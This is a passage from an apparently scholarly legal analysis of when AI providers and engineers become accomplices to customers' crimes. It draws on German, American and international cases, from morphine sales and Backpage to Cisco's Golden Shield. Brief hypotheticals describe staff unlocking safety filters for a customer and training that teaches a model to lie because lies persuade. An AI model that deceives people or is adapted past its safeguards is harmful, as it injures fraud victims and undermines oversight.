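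The BGH (2023) upheld the server hosts' convictions for the criminal organisation, with sentences of up to five years and nine months, but refused to convict them of assisting their customers' crimes as well. To be guilty of assistance, a helper must recognise the essential features of the crime, including what kind of wrong it is and whom or what it attacks, or at least accept them as possible. Safferling (2023) explains in *Doppelter Gehilfenvorsatz bei Bereitstellen von IT-Infrastruktur für Betreiber illegaler Handelsplattformen im Internet* that the hosts accepted only that somebody might commit some crime. When they rented out the servers, they didn't know who the customers were or what they would do. The court refused to lower the standard for online crime, noting that legislators had already closed any gap by making it an offence to run criminal trading platforms.

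English prosecutors would probably have found the case easier, because section 46 covers people who believe that one of several crimes will follow. The Cyberbunker ruling protects AI providers that sell standard access or self-service fine-tuning and know only that some customers are criminals. It gives little protection to engineers who have spent weeks on a customer's scripts, because they know what kind of crime the scripts are for and who the victims will be.

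The table applies both countries' rules to the retirement club's manager. It assumes that the club does nothing but defraud its members and that the fraud takes place.

| The manager's state of mind | Accomplice in England | Section 45 of the 2007 Act | Accomplice in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks fraud possible but unlikely | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |
| Thinks fraud probable, at about 60% | Probably not guilty | Possibly guilty, if going ahead was reckless and unreasonable | Probably not guilty, unless the court considers the risk very high |
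| Knows of the fraud and doesn't care | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Knows of the fraud and wants it to succeed | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |

### A German study of image models

*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to apply German law to AI providers. Two prosecutors from Bavaria's cybercrime office and two legal scholars separately analysed invented cases in which a user generates abuse images. The computer scientists who had written the cases compared the answers, and the whole group discussed the differences until everyone agreed. Britain has a specific offence covering AI tools adapted to make such images, but the German lawyers relied mainly on the general rules on assistance.

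In the base case, a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose model that produces realistic images. The provider used up-to-date safeguards in training but has no control over the model after the download, and its terms of use don't mention abuse images. The user is the principal. The person legally responsible for the model could be an accomplice, but only with at least conditional intent, since carelessness isn't enough for this crime. Later cases change one feature at a time.

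If the original developer modifies a model, it remains responsible. If another firm does, liability shifts mainly to whoever modified the model last, because the original developer is further removed from the user. The original developer can still be liable if its own contribution made the misuse possible. A provider that fine-tunes its own model for a customer therefore can't blame an earlier stage of development. The position is less clear for self-service fine-tuning, where the customer picks the data and the provider's computers do the training.

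It didn't matter whether the provider said the model was for general use, furniture catalogues or advertisements showing people. Advertising nudity could help to prove the provider's intent when other facts also pointed to misuse. If a provider offered the model for making abuse images, as some sellers of fine-tuned models on the dark web do, its intent was clear.

A provider that hosts its own model may learn of abuse, and must then act. Unknowingly storing illegal images isn't a crime, but the provider must remove them promptly once it knows about them. If it knowingly sells user histories containing such images, it could be guilty of distributing them as a principal. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues still advise providers to host their models, because a host can update the safeguards or shut the model down. They add that technical experts may already know enough about likely misuse that avoiding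 the logs helps them little.

According to the study, safeguards must be up to date when the user gets access to the model. That means at the moment of download for a downloadable model and at every request for a hosted one. A provider that leaves a downloadable model online for two years with its original safeguards therefore runs a greater risk with each new download. A provider with outdated safeguards, or none, may appear to have accepted the risk of abuse, which could amount to conditional intent. If its safeguards are current and keep the risk tolerable, a charge of assistance is unlikely.

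Terms of use that forbid abuse images don't protect the provider and may even count against it, because they show that it foresaw the crime. But conditional intent also requires that the provider was willing to accept the crime. A provider that keeps good filters running can plausibly say that it trusted them to work, but it will find it harder to explain why it thought a ban alone would be enough.

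The researchers also say that criminal liability would fall on the company's legal representative and not on employees such as developers, since German criminal law punishes only individuals. But employees may also be liable. In a case about an incomparably graver crime, Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld a woman's conviction for assisting more than 10,000 murders while working as a typist at the Stutthof concentration camp when she was 18 and 19. The court's *Conviction of a Former Civilian Employee at Stutthof Concentration Camp final* (2024) explains that the protection for everyday work did not apply because she knew of the killings. By that reasoning, a junior engineer who knows about a customer's crimes can be an accomplice even if her manager signed the contract.

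A study of this kind can show which facts German prosecutors would probably look at and that four specialists could agree on a reading of the statutes, but not how often prosecutors would bring charges or whether judges would convict. The lawyers' first answers differed, and the paper doesn't report how often or on which points. It also omits the limits on liability for neutral acts and the Cyberbunker ruling, both of which would help a provider that had merely thought abuse possible. Its findings about weak safeguards therefore probably overstate the risk to companies that offer one model to everybody, and are more reliable for a provider that knows its customer. Even for that provider, they cover only one crime under one country's law. German prosecutors can pursue abuse images made by anyone, anywhere, which they can't do for most frauds.

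No court has ruled on the study's conclusions, and in January 2026 the researchers knew of no pending criminal case against a provider of generative AI. (Florida's investigation of OpenAI began three months later, under American law.) They point to a similar episode in Germany. In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a two-year suspended sentence because customers had used the internet service to access abuse images. A higher court overturned the conviction the next year, but no law made providers' position clear until 2007.

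## When a tailored service is taken as proof of purpose

English and German prosecutors could convict the retirement club's manager by proving that he knew about the fraud. An American prosecutor in a court that follows Hand's rule must also prove that he wanted it to succeed, and the manager has said only that the club's business is its own. Few suppliers admit more, so juries usually have to infer purpose from what the supplier did, including what it sold, how much, at what price, and whether it changed anything to suit the buyer.

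### Sugar, yeast and morphine

In the late 1930s, federal prosecutors charged 68 people over 22 illegal stills near Utica, New York. *United States v. Falcone* (1940) concerned five of them, dealers whose sugar, yeast or cans had ended up with the distillers. Learned Hand's appeals court had reversed their convictions, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed on narrower grounds. The dealers were charged with conspiracy, which requires an agreement. Some of them probably knew that a customer was distilling. A witness had heard one of them refuse a distiller credit because "your business is too risky." But prosecutors hadn't shown that the dealers knew the customer was working with others, and nobody can join an agreement he doesn't know about. The government had not charged them with aiding the distilling itself, so the Court didn't decide whether knowingly selling sugar to a distiller makes the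 seller an accomplice.

In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Direct Sales, a mail-order drug wholesaler in Buffalo, New York. Its customer John Tate was supplying morphine to addicts and dealers. He was a doctor in Calhoun Falls, South Carolina, a town of about 2,000 people, and nobody from the company had ever met him.

The average American doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year, or 100 grains. Between November 1937 and January 1940, Tate bought 79,000 half-grain tablets, or 39,500 grains, about 180 times what an average doctor would have needed in that time. In the last six months of 1939, the company sent him 5,000 to 6,000 tablets a month, more than 300 times the normal rate. That was enough for 400 average doses a day, or one each for a fifth of the town.

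Direct Sales had also encouraged Tate. It offered discounts of 50% on narcotics and listed morphine in lots of up to 5,000 tablets, when many competitors stopped at 100. In 1936 the federal narcotics bureau warned the company that convicted doctors were using it as a source and told it how little morphine a normal practice needs. The company stopped listing lots of 5,000 but kept the discounts. When Tate once ordered 1,100 tablets on one form, it sent him 1,000 and advised him to reorder the rest separately, with a red sticker suggesting he anticipate his needs and take advantage of the discounts. He ordered another 1,000 three days later.

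The justices thought the type of goods mattered in two ways. Anybody might want sugar, but few people other than addicts buy morphine outside the legal channels, so a seller can infer much more about the buyer from a huge order for morphine. A seller who pushes such goods on a buyer like Tate is also trying to increase an illegal trade, because discounts create hardly any new lawful demand for morphine. The Court concluded that Direct Sales had joined "both mind and hand" with Tate. In the 2025 gun case, Justice Kagan used *Direct Sales* as her example of a supplier that did aid a crime.

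The justices limited the *Direct Sales* ruling in a footnote. An occasional sale by an indifferent seller would not be conspiracy, even if the goods were restricted. They thought that even repeated sales to a known wrongdoer might not be conspiracy if the seller did nothing to stimulate them. A provider could rely on that footnote if it merely kept a fraudster's standard account open, but its claim would be much weaker if its engineers kept retraining his model to get more replies from victims.

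Selling general access to a chatbot is more like selling sugar than selling morphine. But a provider that trains its model to refuse detailed questions about nerve agents has judged that ability dangerous, so a customer who asks to have it unlocked gives the provider some indication of what he may intend. The comparison with morphine is imperfect because Congress had restricted morphine, while many of the limits on AI models are the providers' own policies.

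### The answering service

*People v. Lauria* (California Court of Appeal, 1967) grew out of an investigation of call girls in Los Angeles. Louis Lauria ran a telephone answering service, and a policewoman signed up for it, hinting broadly that she was a prostitute. His office manager assured her that the service was "about as safe as you can get." After his arrest, Lauria complained that a competitor had 60 or 70 prostitutes as customers while he had only nine or ten. He admitted knowing that one customer, Terry, was a prostitute, because he had been her client, and that she was paying for 500 calls a month.

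Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to commit prostitution, arguing that he must have intended to help because he knew what his customers did and kept taking their messages. The court agreed that he knew, but upheld the dismissal of the charge because his knowledge didn't prove that he meant to further the business. From earlier cases, it identified three situations in which a jury may infer purpose from a supplier's knowledge. Those earlier cases involved conspiracy, so prosecutors also had to prove an agreement, but the intent required is close to what Hand required of an accomplice.

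A court may infer purpose when the supplier has acquired a stake in the venture. The court's example in Lauria was an English landlord who let a room to a prostitute at a grossly inflated rent. Lauria himself had charged his call-girl customers the same as everybody else. An AI provider that took 10% of the retirement club's receipts would clearly have a stake, and one that charged the club three times its usual price probably would too. Ordinary fees are harder to classify. Direct Sales charged less than its larger rivals, but the Supreme Court still found that the company had a stake in profits it knew could come only from Tate's illegal sales. On that view, a provider paid at the normal rate might have a stake in a customer that has no honest income.

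A court may also infer purpose when the goods or services have no legitimate use. The California judges mentioned marked cards, loaded dice, and a wire service that supplied racing information useful only to illegal bookmakers. They also cited a 1763 case in which a lawyer drew up papers transferring a girl's apprenticeship from a musician to Sir Francis Delaval. Delaval had no means of teaching music, so Lord Mansfield held that the lawyer must have known the girl was meant for prostitution. In such a case, the nature of the service proves both knowledge and purpose. An answering service, by contrast, has plenty of honest customers, and the court pointed out that nurses and nightclub entertainers also get calls at odd hours.

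The third situation is a grossly disproportionate volume of business, as in Tate's orders for morphine. The volume can be out of proportion to the buyer's lawful needs or to the rest of the seller's trade. A small AI firm that earns 80% of its income from one fraudster is exposed on the second ground, even if each job is modest.

The court thought that knowledge alone might be enough for serious crimes. It said that the operator of an answering service might be chargeable on that basis if he kept serving customers he knew were using it to extort ransom, distribute heroin or pass counterfeit money. The same might apply to someone who sold gasoline to a buyer he knew was making Molotov cocktails for terrorists. But prostitution was a misdemeanour, and the court held that knowledge alone was not enough for misdemeanours. It declined to decide whether knowledge would be enough for every felony,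 and was particularly doubtful about acts that are crimes only because a statute forbids them.

Stealing pensioners' savings is wrong whether or not a statute forbids it, and is closer to passing counterfeit money than to running a brothel. A California prosecutor could therefore cite *Lauria* against the indifferent manager. But the court only said that such a supplier "might be" chargeable, it didn't have to decide the point, and its decisions don't bind courts in other states.

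Direct evidence of purpose makes these inferences unnecessary. The California Court of Appeal decided *People v. Roy* on the same day as Lauria's case. Theresa Roy, who also ran an answering service, had gone further than Lauria by referring a supposed prostitute to a woman who could bring her business. An engineer who advises a fraudster on which pensioners to approach first has done much the same.

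### Backpage and FedEx

The Just Security guide looks for signs of purpose in two more recent prosecutions, one of executives at the classified-advertising site Backpage and the other of the courier FedEx. Federal agents seized Backpage in 2018, and prosecutors charged seven people with offences including intentionally facilitating prostitution. According to the indictment, staff removed explicit offers of sex for money from advertisements before approving them, and coached advertisers on how to get past the site's own moderators. The company also limited how many reports it sent to the national centre for missing and exploited children, and pursued the market in prostitution advertising when its competitor Craigslist closed its adult section.

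The chief executive and the sales director pleaded guilty and testified against their colleagues. In 2023 a jury convicted two other executives of conspiring to facilitate prostitution, but convicted the co-founder Michael Lacey of only one money-laundering count. Prosecutors dropped their case against FedEx, which had kept carrying parcels for illegal online pharmacies.

Just Security draws three tests from the contrast. The first is how granular the help was. Backpage's employees worked on individual advertisements, whereas FedEx picked up and delivered parcels. The second is who benefited. Advice on disguising an offer of sex is useful only to people selling sex, but legal and illegal pharmacies both need parcels delivered. It is hard to accuse a business of wanting the crimes if it treats criminals the same as its other customers. The third is business strategy. Backpage had built much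 of its business around prostitution, while online pharmacies were a small part of FedEx's.

Two cases are a thin basis for general tests, especially as no judge or jury decided the FedEx case and prosecutors didn't explain why they dropped it. But *Direct Sales* supports all three tests. The company helped Tate with an individual order, it sold him a drug in amounts he could not lawfully have used, and its marketing attracted doctors who committed narcotics offences. About 55 of the 204 doctors convicted of such offences (27%) were its customers, although they could have bought from any of more than 1,350 wholesalers.

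The tests favour AI companies that sell one general model to everybody. Just Security suggests that prosecutors would look for evidence that staff configured a model to get round its safety filters, told users how to generate illegal content, or designed features for criminal use. It also warns that a company takes on more risk by tailoring a system for a market known for illegal activity.

### What an honest customer would also want

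Every fine-tuning contract involves detailed work for one customer, so a careless reading of these tests would make every custom model suspicious. A hospital that pays engineers to fit a model to its discharge letters gets more detailed help than Backpage gave anyone. Tailoring is evidence that the provider wanted the customer's project to succeed, but a prosecutor still has to show that the project was a crime.

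One way to judge whether tailoring shows purpose is to ask what the provider would have built for an honest customer in the same trade. Features that both versions would share prove little. In the table, the retirement club has 300 members, and the manager already knows that its investment doesn't exist.

| What the club asks for | Would an honest club want it? | What it suggests about purpose |
|---|---|---|
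| Letters in the club's own style | Yes | Nothing |
| A tone that suits people over 75 | Yes, if that is its members' age | Very little |
| Capacity for 90,000 letters a month | Only for a very large recruitment drive | A volume of business out of proportion to lawful need |
| A fee of 10% of the money that comes in | Sometimes, since salespeople often work on commission | A stake in the fraud |
| Rewording until the banks' fraud warnings stop appearing | Hardly ever, since it would ask the banks why they were warning people | Help that is useful mainly to a fraudster |

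If the manager believed the club was honest, the first four requests would prove nothing against him, because a supplier can't want a crime he doesn't know about. The last request might, because he, like Delaval's lawyer, would find it hard to explain what else he thought the work was for.

If the law requires purpose, this comparison protects a provider that finishes ordinary work for a customer it has learned is a criminal. The letters in the first row are no more useful to a thief than to anyone else. The comparison protects the provider less if its engineers also did the last job, even at the normal price. The manager can say he was indifferent, but someone on his team worked for days on a problem that only a fraudster has.

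The comparison can also mislead. A security firm might ask for a model that writes convincing scam emails so it can test whether its clients' employees fall for them. If the engineers looked only at the output, this job would seem worse than the retirement club's letters. To judge it properly, they would have to know who received the emails and what happened to anyone who clicked.

### File-sharing software and guns

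Civil courts have faced similar questions, mostly in cases about general products. In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer v. Grokster* (2005), film and music companies sued two firms that gave away file-sharing software that people used mainly to copy music and films illegally. The software also had lawful uses, and a federal appeals court thought this protected the firms. The Supreme Court disagreed because separate evidence showed that the firms wanted people to infringe copyright.

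*U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) describes three kinds of evidence. The firms tried to attract former users of Napster, an earlier service that had shut down after losing in court. They made no attempt to develop filters. They also earned money from advertisements, so their income rose with the amount of copying. The justices said that neither the lack of filters nor knowledge of the copying would have been enough by itself. For an AI company, the equivalent might be a sales plan aimed at customers whom other providers had thrown out for abuse.

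The gun makers in *Smith & Wesson* won partly because Mexico had no such evidence. Mexico argued that the companies designed some guns to appeal to the drug cartels, including models with Spanish names and images from Mexican history. Justice Kagan answered that many law-abiding people also like these guns. Designing a product that criminals prefer is therefore weak evidence of purpose when many other people want it too.

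Mexico also did not identify particular criminal sales, and it accused all the manufacturers of helping an unknown number of dealers. The Court said that such a broad accusation required proof of "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance," a point Justice Sonia Sotomayor later summarised in her separate opinion in *Cox v. Sony*. The manufacturers sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico could not show that the manufacturers knew which dealers were supplying the cartels. A suit against the provider of the retirement club's model would involve one contract, one named customer and no middleman.

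### The narrow meaning of "tailored" in *Cox*

In March 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Cox* that a service provider is liable for contributory copyright infringement, a civil wrong, only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, said a copyright owner can prove that intent in only two ways, by showing that the provider induced the infringement or that it supplied a service "tailored to that infringement." Cox, an internet provider whose subscribers were pirating music, had cut off only 32 of them for infringement in about two years, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

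Thomas defined a tailored service as one "not capable of 'substantial' or 'commercially significant' noninfringing uses," so fine-tuning a model for a pirate is not enough on its own to meet the definition. His example of something outside the definition was the Betamax, an early home video recorder. People could use it to copy and sell television programmes, but they could also record a programme to watch later, so its maker was not liable. By the same reasoning, Cox's internet connections were plainly not tailored to piracy.

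Suppose a music pirate pays a provider to fine-tune a model until it reproduces one singer's lyrics on request. In everyday language, the provider has tailored the model to infringement. But if the model can still write new songs, answer letters and translate Portuguese, it has substantial lawful uses and probably isn't tailored in Thomas's sense. Few fine-tuned models would meet his definition, because most keep most of their general abilities. Even the scam-writing model has a lawful use for the security firm.

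The copyright owner could argue that the "service" was the fine-tuning, not the resulting model, since teaching the model those lyrics had little use besides infringement. Thomas also wrote that Cox "did not tailor its service to make copyright infringement easier", which is closer to the everyday meaning of "tailor". Ochoa points out that Thomas cites Justice Ginsburg's opinion in *Grokster* for the tailoring rule, but that opinion never uses the word "tailored" and only three justices supported it. Still, Thomas stated his definition clearly, and a lower court would be bold to ignore it.

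Inducement would be the better argument against the pirate's engineers. Thomas defined it as actively encouraging infringement through specific acts, and *Grokster* covers people who instruct others in how to infringe. An engineer who explains which prompts bring out the complete lyrics has given that kind of instruction. If the engineers merely did the training to order and said nothing to encourage the copying, the owner's case is weaker. (The provider might still have infringed directly by copying the lyrics to train on them, which doesn't depend on the customer's conduct at all.)

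Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win, but thought the majority had no good reason to limit liability to these two routes. She would have applied the ordinary law of aiding and abetting. Under that law, she wrote, judges can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, may have intended to help with the shooting even if he didn't want it to happen.

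The plaintiffs still lost under her approach because Cox knew too little. The notices it received identified a connection but not the person using it, so the pirate might have been anyone in the household, or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. She concluded that Cox was at most indifferent, which is not enough. A provider that has spent three months fitting a model to one customer can't claim that kind of ignorance. If it learned during that time that the customer was certain to use the model for a crime, it is in much the same position as the man with the gun.

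She also pointed out that under the majority's rule, an internet provider would owe copyright owners nothing even if it knowingly sold a connection to a company whose website hosts only pirated material, or to a man who says another provider cut him off for piracy.

### How far a copyright ruling reaches

The ruling in *Cox* doesn't bind a criminal court deciding whether an engineer aided a fraud. Thomas gave a reason for keeping liability narrow that is specific to copyright. The Copyright Act doesn't expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, and the justices were reluctant to go beyond the forms of liability they had already recognised. By contrast, Congress has expressly made aiding a federal crime punishable, and it has never limited prosecutors to two ways of proving the helper's intent.

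*Direct Sales* would also be hard to explain under the *Cox* definition. Morphine has an obvious and substantial lawful use, so a company selling it to a doctor supplies nothing "tailored" to crime in Thomas's sense. The Supreme Court looked instead at the volume, the discounts and the advice on order forms, which together showed what the seller wanted. A defence lawyer could reconcile the two cases by describing the discounts as inducement. An AI provider would still be exposed, because encouraging a known criminal to buy more would then be enough for liability.

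Defence lawyers can nonetheless cite *Cox* for the general point that a supplier's knowledge doesn't prove its intent, which the Court had already made in the gun case and in *Taamneh*. Ochoa expects them to try the argument in trademark cases, where a supplier can currently be liable for continuing to sell to someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. He reports that in April 2026 the justices sent a similar suit against another internet provider back to a lower court to reconsider, and that one court had already distinguished *Cox*.

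He also criticises the majority for treating a service like a product. The maker of the Betamax sold a machine and never dealt with the buyer again, whereas a service provider has a continuing relationship with the customer and can end it. This objection is especially strong for AI providers that host the models they tailor.

### Purpose inside an AI company

Companies often pay people to rate a model's answers during training, and Henderson and colleagues consider raters who reward harmful answers. Whether this shows the company's purpose depends on why the raters did so. If the company's written instructions told them to, a prosecutor would hardly need to infer purpose. If a few raters were malicious or careless and nobody checked, the company was negligent or perhaps reckless. A harder case arises if the instructions tell raters to reward persuasive letters and the model learns to lie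 because lies persuade. The company wanted persuasion, and a jury would have to decide whether it also wanted the lies. That might depend on what managers did when testers reported them.

Henderson and colleagues think that AI companies should have neither broad immunity nor broad liability, and that judges should look closely at the technical details of how a model works. In their example, a model that helps chemists design cancer drugs may also contain knowledge of how chemicals harm people, and might give instructions for making a new neurotoxin when prompted. Engineers could spend a year tailoring such a model and leave only evidence that they wanted to cure cancer. The evidence would change if they agreed to a customer's request to train the model to prefer more toxic molecules, although a laboratory that studies antidotes might have a good reason to ask for this.

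The U.S. Justice Department has indicated that it won't pursue neutral suppliers. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its criminal division, told a cryptocurrency audience that developers of "neutral tools" who have no criminal intent should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse of them. He said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime", and that the law is the same for every technology. Just Security infers that federal prosecutors are less likely to charge AI companies without clear evidence of intent. That seems right for general products, but a speech doesn't bind courts or state prosecutors, and the department can change its position. The speech also gives little reassurance to a provider that has removed a filter for one suspicious customer, because a tool adapted to one person's crime is no longer neutral.

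The speech came about two weeks after the verdict in the Tornado Cash case. Tornado Cash is software that pools users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't trace who sent what to whom. Prosecutors said that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder more than $1 billion, and they charged Roman Storm, one of its founders, with three conspiracies. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but deadlocked on the other two counts, conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions. Prosecutors may retry counts on which a jury deadlocks, because a deadlock is not an acquittal.

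Prosecutors won a conviction under a law against moving money known to come from crime, so they didn't have to prove that Storm wanted the hackers' thefts to succeed. Storm and his colleagues offered everyone the same software, and the jury's disagreement on the other counts suggests how hard it is to prove that the makers of a general tool joined in their users' crimes. If a developer had altered the software at the hackers' request, prosecutors would have had a much more direct argument.

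Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI over the university shooting also concerns a product that anyone could use. On the facts prosecutors have made public, the accused got no special treatment and OpenAI had no business strategy built around people like him, so two of the three tests favour OpenAI.

The granularity test is harder to apply, because ChatGPT answered the accused man's own questions and each answer was in a sense made for him. But the test is useful because detailed help is usually evidence of what the helper was thinking. When Backpage's staff rewrote an advertisement, they had read it and knew why the advertiser wanted it changed. As far as prosecutors have said, no OpenAI employee read the conversations before the shooting, so even closely fitted answers are poor evidence that anyone at the company wanted him to kill. In a tailoring case, the prosecutor can ask the engineer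 who did the work what they knew.

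## Tailored systems for governments that commit abuses

Suppose an interior ministry hires a provider to fine-tune a model that reads citizens' messages and ranks the writers by how likely they are to belong to a banned religion. The police arrest the people at the top of the list and torture them until they renounce their faith. Unlike the retirement club's directors, the ministry's officials probably don't risk prison in their own country, because their government wrote the ban, runs the police and chooses whom to prosecute. The engineers who helped them may have broken no law that anyone there will enforce.

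International criminal law applies regardless of local law. It covers genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity (acts such as murder, torture or persecution in a widespread or systematic attack on civilians), and it also applies to people who help commit them. But it leaves out much of what repressive governments do. A police force that reads a journalist's email and jails her for two nights has violated her rights but, in most cases, hasn't committed an international crime, so its software supplier isn't an accomplice to one. International courts also try individuals, not companies, as Hajdin points out in *Neutral Business Assistance and the Limits of Complicity Under International Criminal Law*, so the defendants would be the provider's engineers and executives.

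### What counts as help

An accomplice's help must have a substantial effect on the crime, but that effect can be indirect. The Ninth Circuit's *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2023), a US federal appeals court ruling on Chinese internet surveillance, reviews the main precedents. One concerns Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, who armed rebels in Sierra Leone while they were committing atrocities against civilians. He also gave them satellite phones, a long-range radio and people to operate it. The judges who upheld his conviction in 2013 said that supplying innocuous objects can be criminal help, depending on the effect in the particular case. A guesthouse he provided also counted against him, even though people had used it for peace talks as well as arms deals.

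Identifying victims can also make someone responsible for crimes against them. An American tribunal at Nuremberg held Waldemar Klingelhoefer responsible for killings partly because he had found and assessed lists of Communist officials and given the lists to his unit's leaders. The United Nations tribunal for Rwanda found that an army chaplain, Emmanuel Rukundo, had aided killings by pointing out Tutsi refugees to soldiers, who took them away. The engineers who trained the ministry's model didn't identify anyone themselves, but they built a system that does, and the Ninth Circuit considered a similar difference unimportant.

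For about a year, it looked as though help might also have to be aimed at the crimes to count as complicity. Momčilo Perišić, the chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff, had sent weapons and officers to the Bosnian Serb army, which was fighting a war and also massacring civilians. In February 2013, appeal judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia acquitted him of aiding the massacres because his help was not "specifically directed" towards them. A company selling general police software could have used the same defence, since the police also investigate ordinary crimes.

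The court that upheld Taylor's conviction rejected the requirement later that year. A different panel of the Yugoslav tribunal's own appeal judges also rejected it in the *Šainović* case in January 2014, and the tribunal confirmed that rejection in 2015. The requirement would have done little to protect the ministry's provider anyway, because a model trained to find members of one religion is about as specifically directed as software can be.

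### What the helper must know or want

These tribunals required the helper to know that his acts would assist the crime, or to be aware of a substantial likelihood that they would, but not to want the crime. He didn't need to know exactly which crime would follow if he knew that one of several probably would and one of them did. The ministry's engineers would meet this standard if they had read credible reports of torture and knew what the police did with the list.

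The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, sets a different standard. Article 25(3)(c) covers a person who assists a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Read strictly, it is close to Learned Hand's rule, and an engineer who cares only about the fee is not guilty. David Scheffer, who led the American negotiators, and several scholars read "purpose" more broadly. They connect it to the treaty's general definition of intent, which includes being aware that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events. An engineer who knows that the police torture everyone they arrest from the list meets that definition, even if she does not want the torture to happen.

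The Ninth Circuit described the phrase as a compromise between the stricter test some countries wanted and the knowledge standard that courts had used since the 1940s. It also noted that the treaty doesn't define "purpose", which could mean the helper's only purpose, the main one, or one that judges infer from what the helper knew. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) suggests that the requirement may apply only before the International Criminal Court, and adds that it doesn't require helpers to share the principal's aims. To be liable, someone who helps with a genocide must know that the killers mean to destroy a people but need not share that aim.

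Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court don't have to prove that a defendant acted for the purpose of facilitating a crime if a group committed it. Article 25(3)(d) covers anyone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose, knowing that the group intends to commit it. In 2014 the court used this provision to convict Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who had helped to supply an attack on a village. Police officers who arrest and torture religious believers as a matter of policy would probably be such a group. An engineer who knowingly contributed to their crimes could therefore be liable even if he was indifferent to them and the court read "purpose" strictly.

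The court's larger weakness is that it can normally try only crimes committed on a member state's territory or by a member state's nationals, unless the UN Security Council refers the case. The United States, China and Iran are not members.

### Two sellers of poison

The nearest precedents for a provider are cases against chemical suppliers. Bruno Tesch owned a Hamburg firm that sold Zyklon B, a pesticide gas, and supplied large quantities to the SS, which used it to murder people at Auschwitz. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg convicted him and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, of war crimes, and both were hanged. Selling a pesticide was legal, so the case depended on whether they knew what the SS was doing with it. Former employees testified that a report on one of Tesch's business trips mentioned gassing human beings.

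The court acquitted the firm's technician, Joachim Drosihn. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, told it that Drosihn's knowledge couldn't make him guilty if he had no power to influence or prevent the supply. That rule would protect a junior engineer at an AI company better than modern German law does, since a German court convicted the Stutthof typist, who had no power over the camp. But a fine-tuning engineer has more influence over her product than Drosihn had over his firm's deliveries, because she creates it.

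An American tribunal also tried managers of the chemical company IG Farben over sales of the same gas to the same buyer. It acquitted them on that charge because, unlike in Tesch's case, the evidence didn't show that they knew of the gas's criminal use.

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Saddam Hussein's government more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. The chemical has uses in the textile industry, but Iraq made mustard gas from it and dropped the gas on Iranians and on its own Kurdish citizens. Dutch courts convicted him of complicity in war crimes, and in 2009 the country's supreme court set his sentence at 16 and a half years. The courts acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors hadn't shown that he knew of any plan to destroy the Kurds as a people.

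Van Anraat resembles an indifferent provider because he made money and had no known quarrel with the victims. Neither he nor Tesch altered the product for the crime, and both were convicted for supplying ordinary chemicals. A provider that trains a model to find believers has gone further by adapting its product. But its knowledge of the customer's plans would be harder to prove, because a list of names can be used for anything from leafleting to killing, while mustard gas has one obvious use in a war.

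### Cisco and China's Golden Shield

The most detailed modern allegations about tailored technology concern Cisco, a Californian maker of networking equipment. In 1999 the Chinese Communist Party banned Falun Gong, a religious movement, and began a campaign to make its followers renounce their beliefs. Thirteen Chinese nationals and one American sued Cisco and two of its executives in 2011. They alleged that Cisco had helped build the Golden Shield, a national surveillance system, and that the police had used it to find them or their relatives, who were then tortured.

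The plaintiffs alleged that Cisco did more than sell routers. According to their complaint, it analysed how Falun Gong followers behaved online and built a library of "signatures" for recognising them, which it updated through regular software upgrades. It also allegedly helped combine databases on believers' families, contacts and past interrogations into a system that police at every level of government could search. The complaint also accused Cisco of adding a tool for spotting the pictures that believers emailed to one another, helping with a national video network, training agents of the office that ran the campaign, and maintaining the system from San Jose. Some plaintiffs said that interrogators had used information from the system to threaten their relatives.

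They also described what Cisco knew. One of its presentations allegedly named *douzheng*, the Party's term for a violent campaign against an enemy, as a purpose of the project. Shareholders proposed human rights resolutions in seven of the years between 2002 and 2010, and consultants sent the company news reports about the persecution.

Some of the documents became public outside the lawsuit. eWeek's *Cisco Denies China Censorship Complicity* describes a 90-page slide deck that came up at a Senate hearing. One slide covered the Chinese government's efforts to suppress Falun Gong, and the next listed technical training and maintenance under the heading "Cisco Opportunity". A presentation described in AP's *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (2026) promised that Cisco's products could identify more than 90% of Falun Gong material on the web.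 It is less clear whose views the documents express. In one case AP describes, Cisco was quoting a Chinese official when it called the movement an "evil cult".

Cisco denies the accusations. It has said that it sells the same equipment in China as everywhere else, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cisco Systems lawsuits (re China)*. If that is true, Cisco is in a similar position to a company selling general access to a chatbot. But an honest police force would have had no use for the signature library if it existed as the plaintiffs describe it. The case against Cisco therefore depends on whether the customisation took place, and no court has heard evidence on that.

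A trial judge dismissed the case in 2014. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit revived most of it, assuming the allegations to be true, as courts must at that stage. It held that knowingly giving help that has a substantial effect on a crime is enough for liability under international law, and that the complaint described such help. The judges gave weight to the claim that China couldn't have built such a system itself at the time. They were not persuaded by the argument that the Golden Shield also served ordinary policing.

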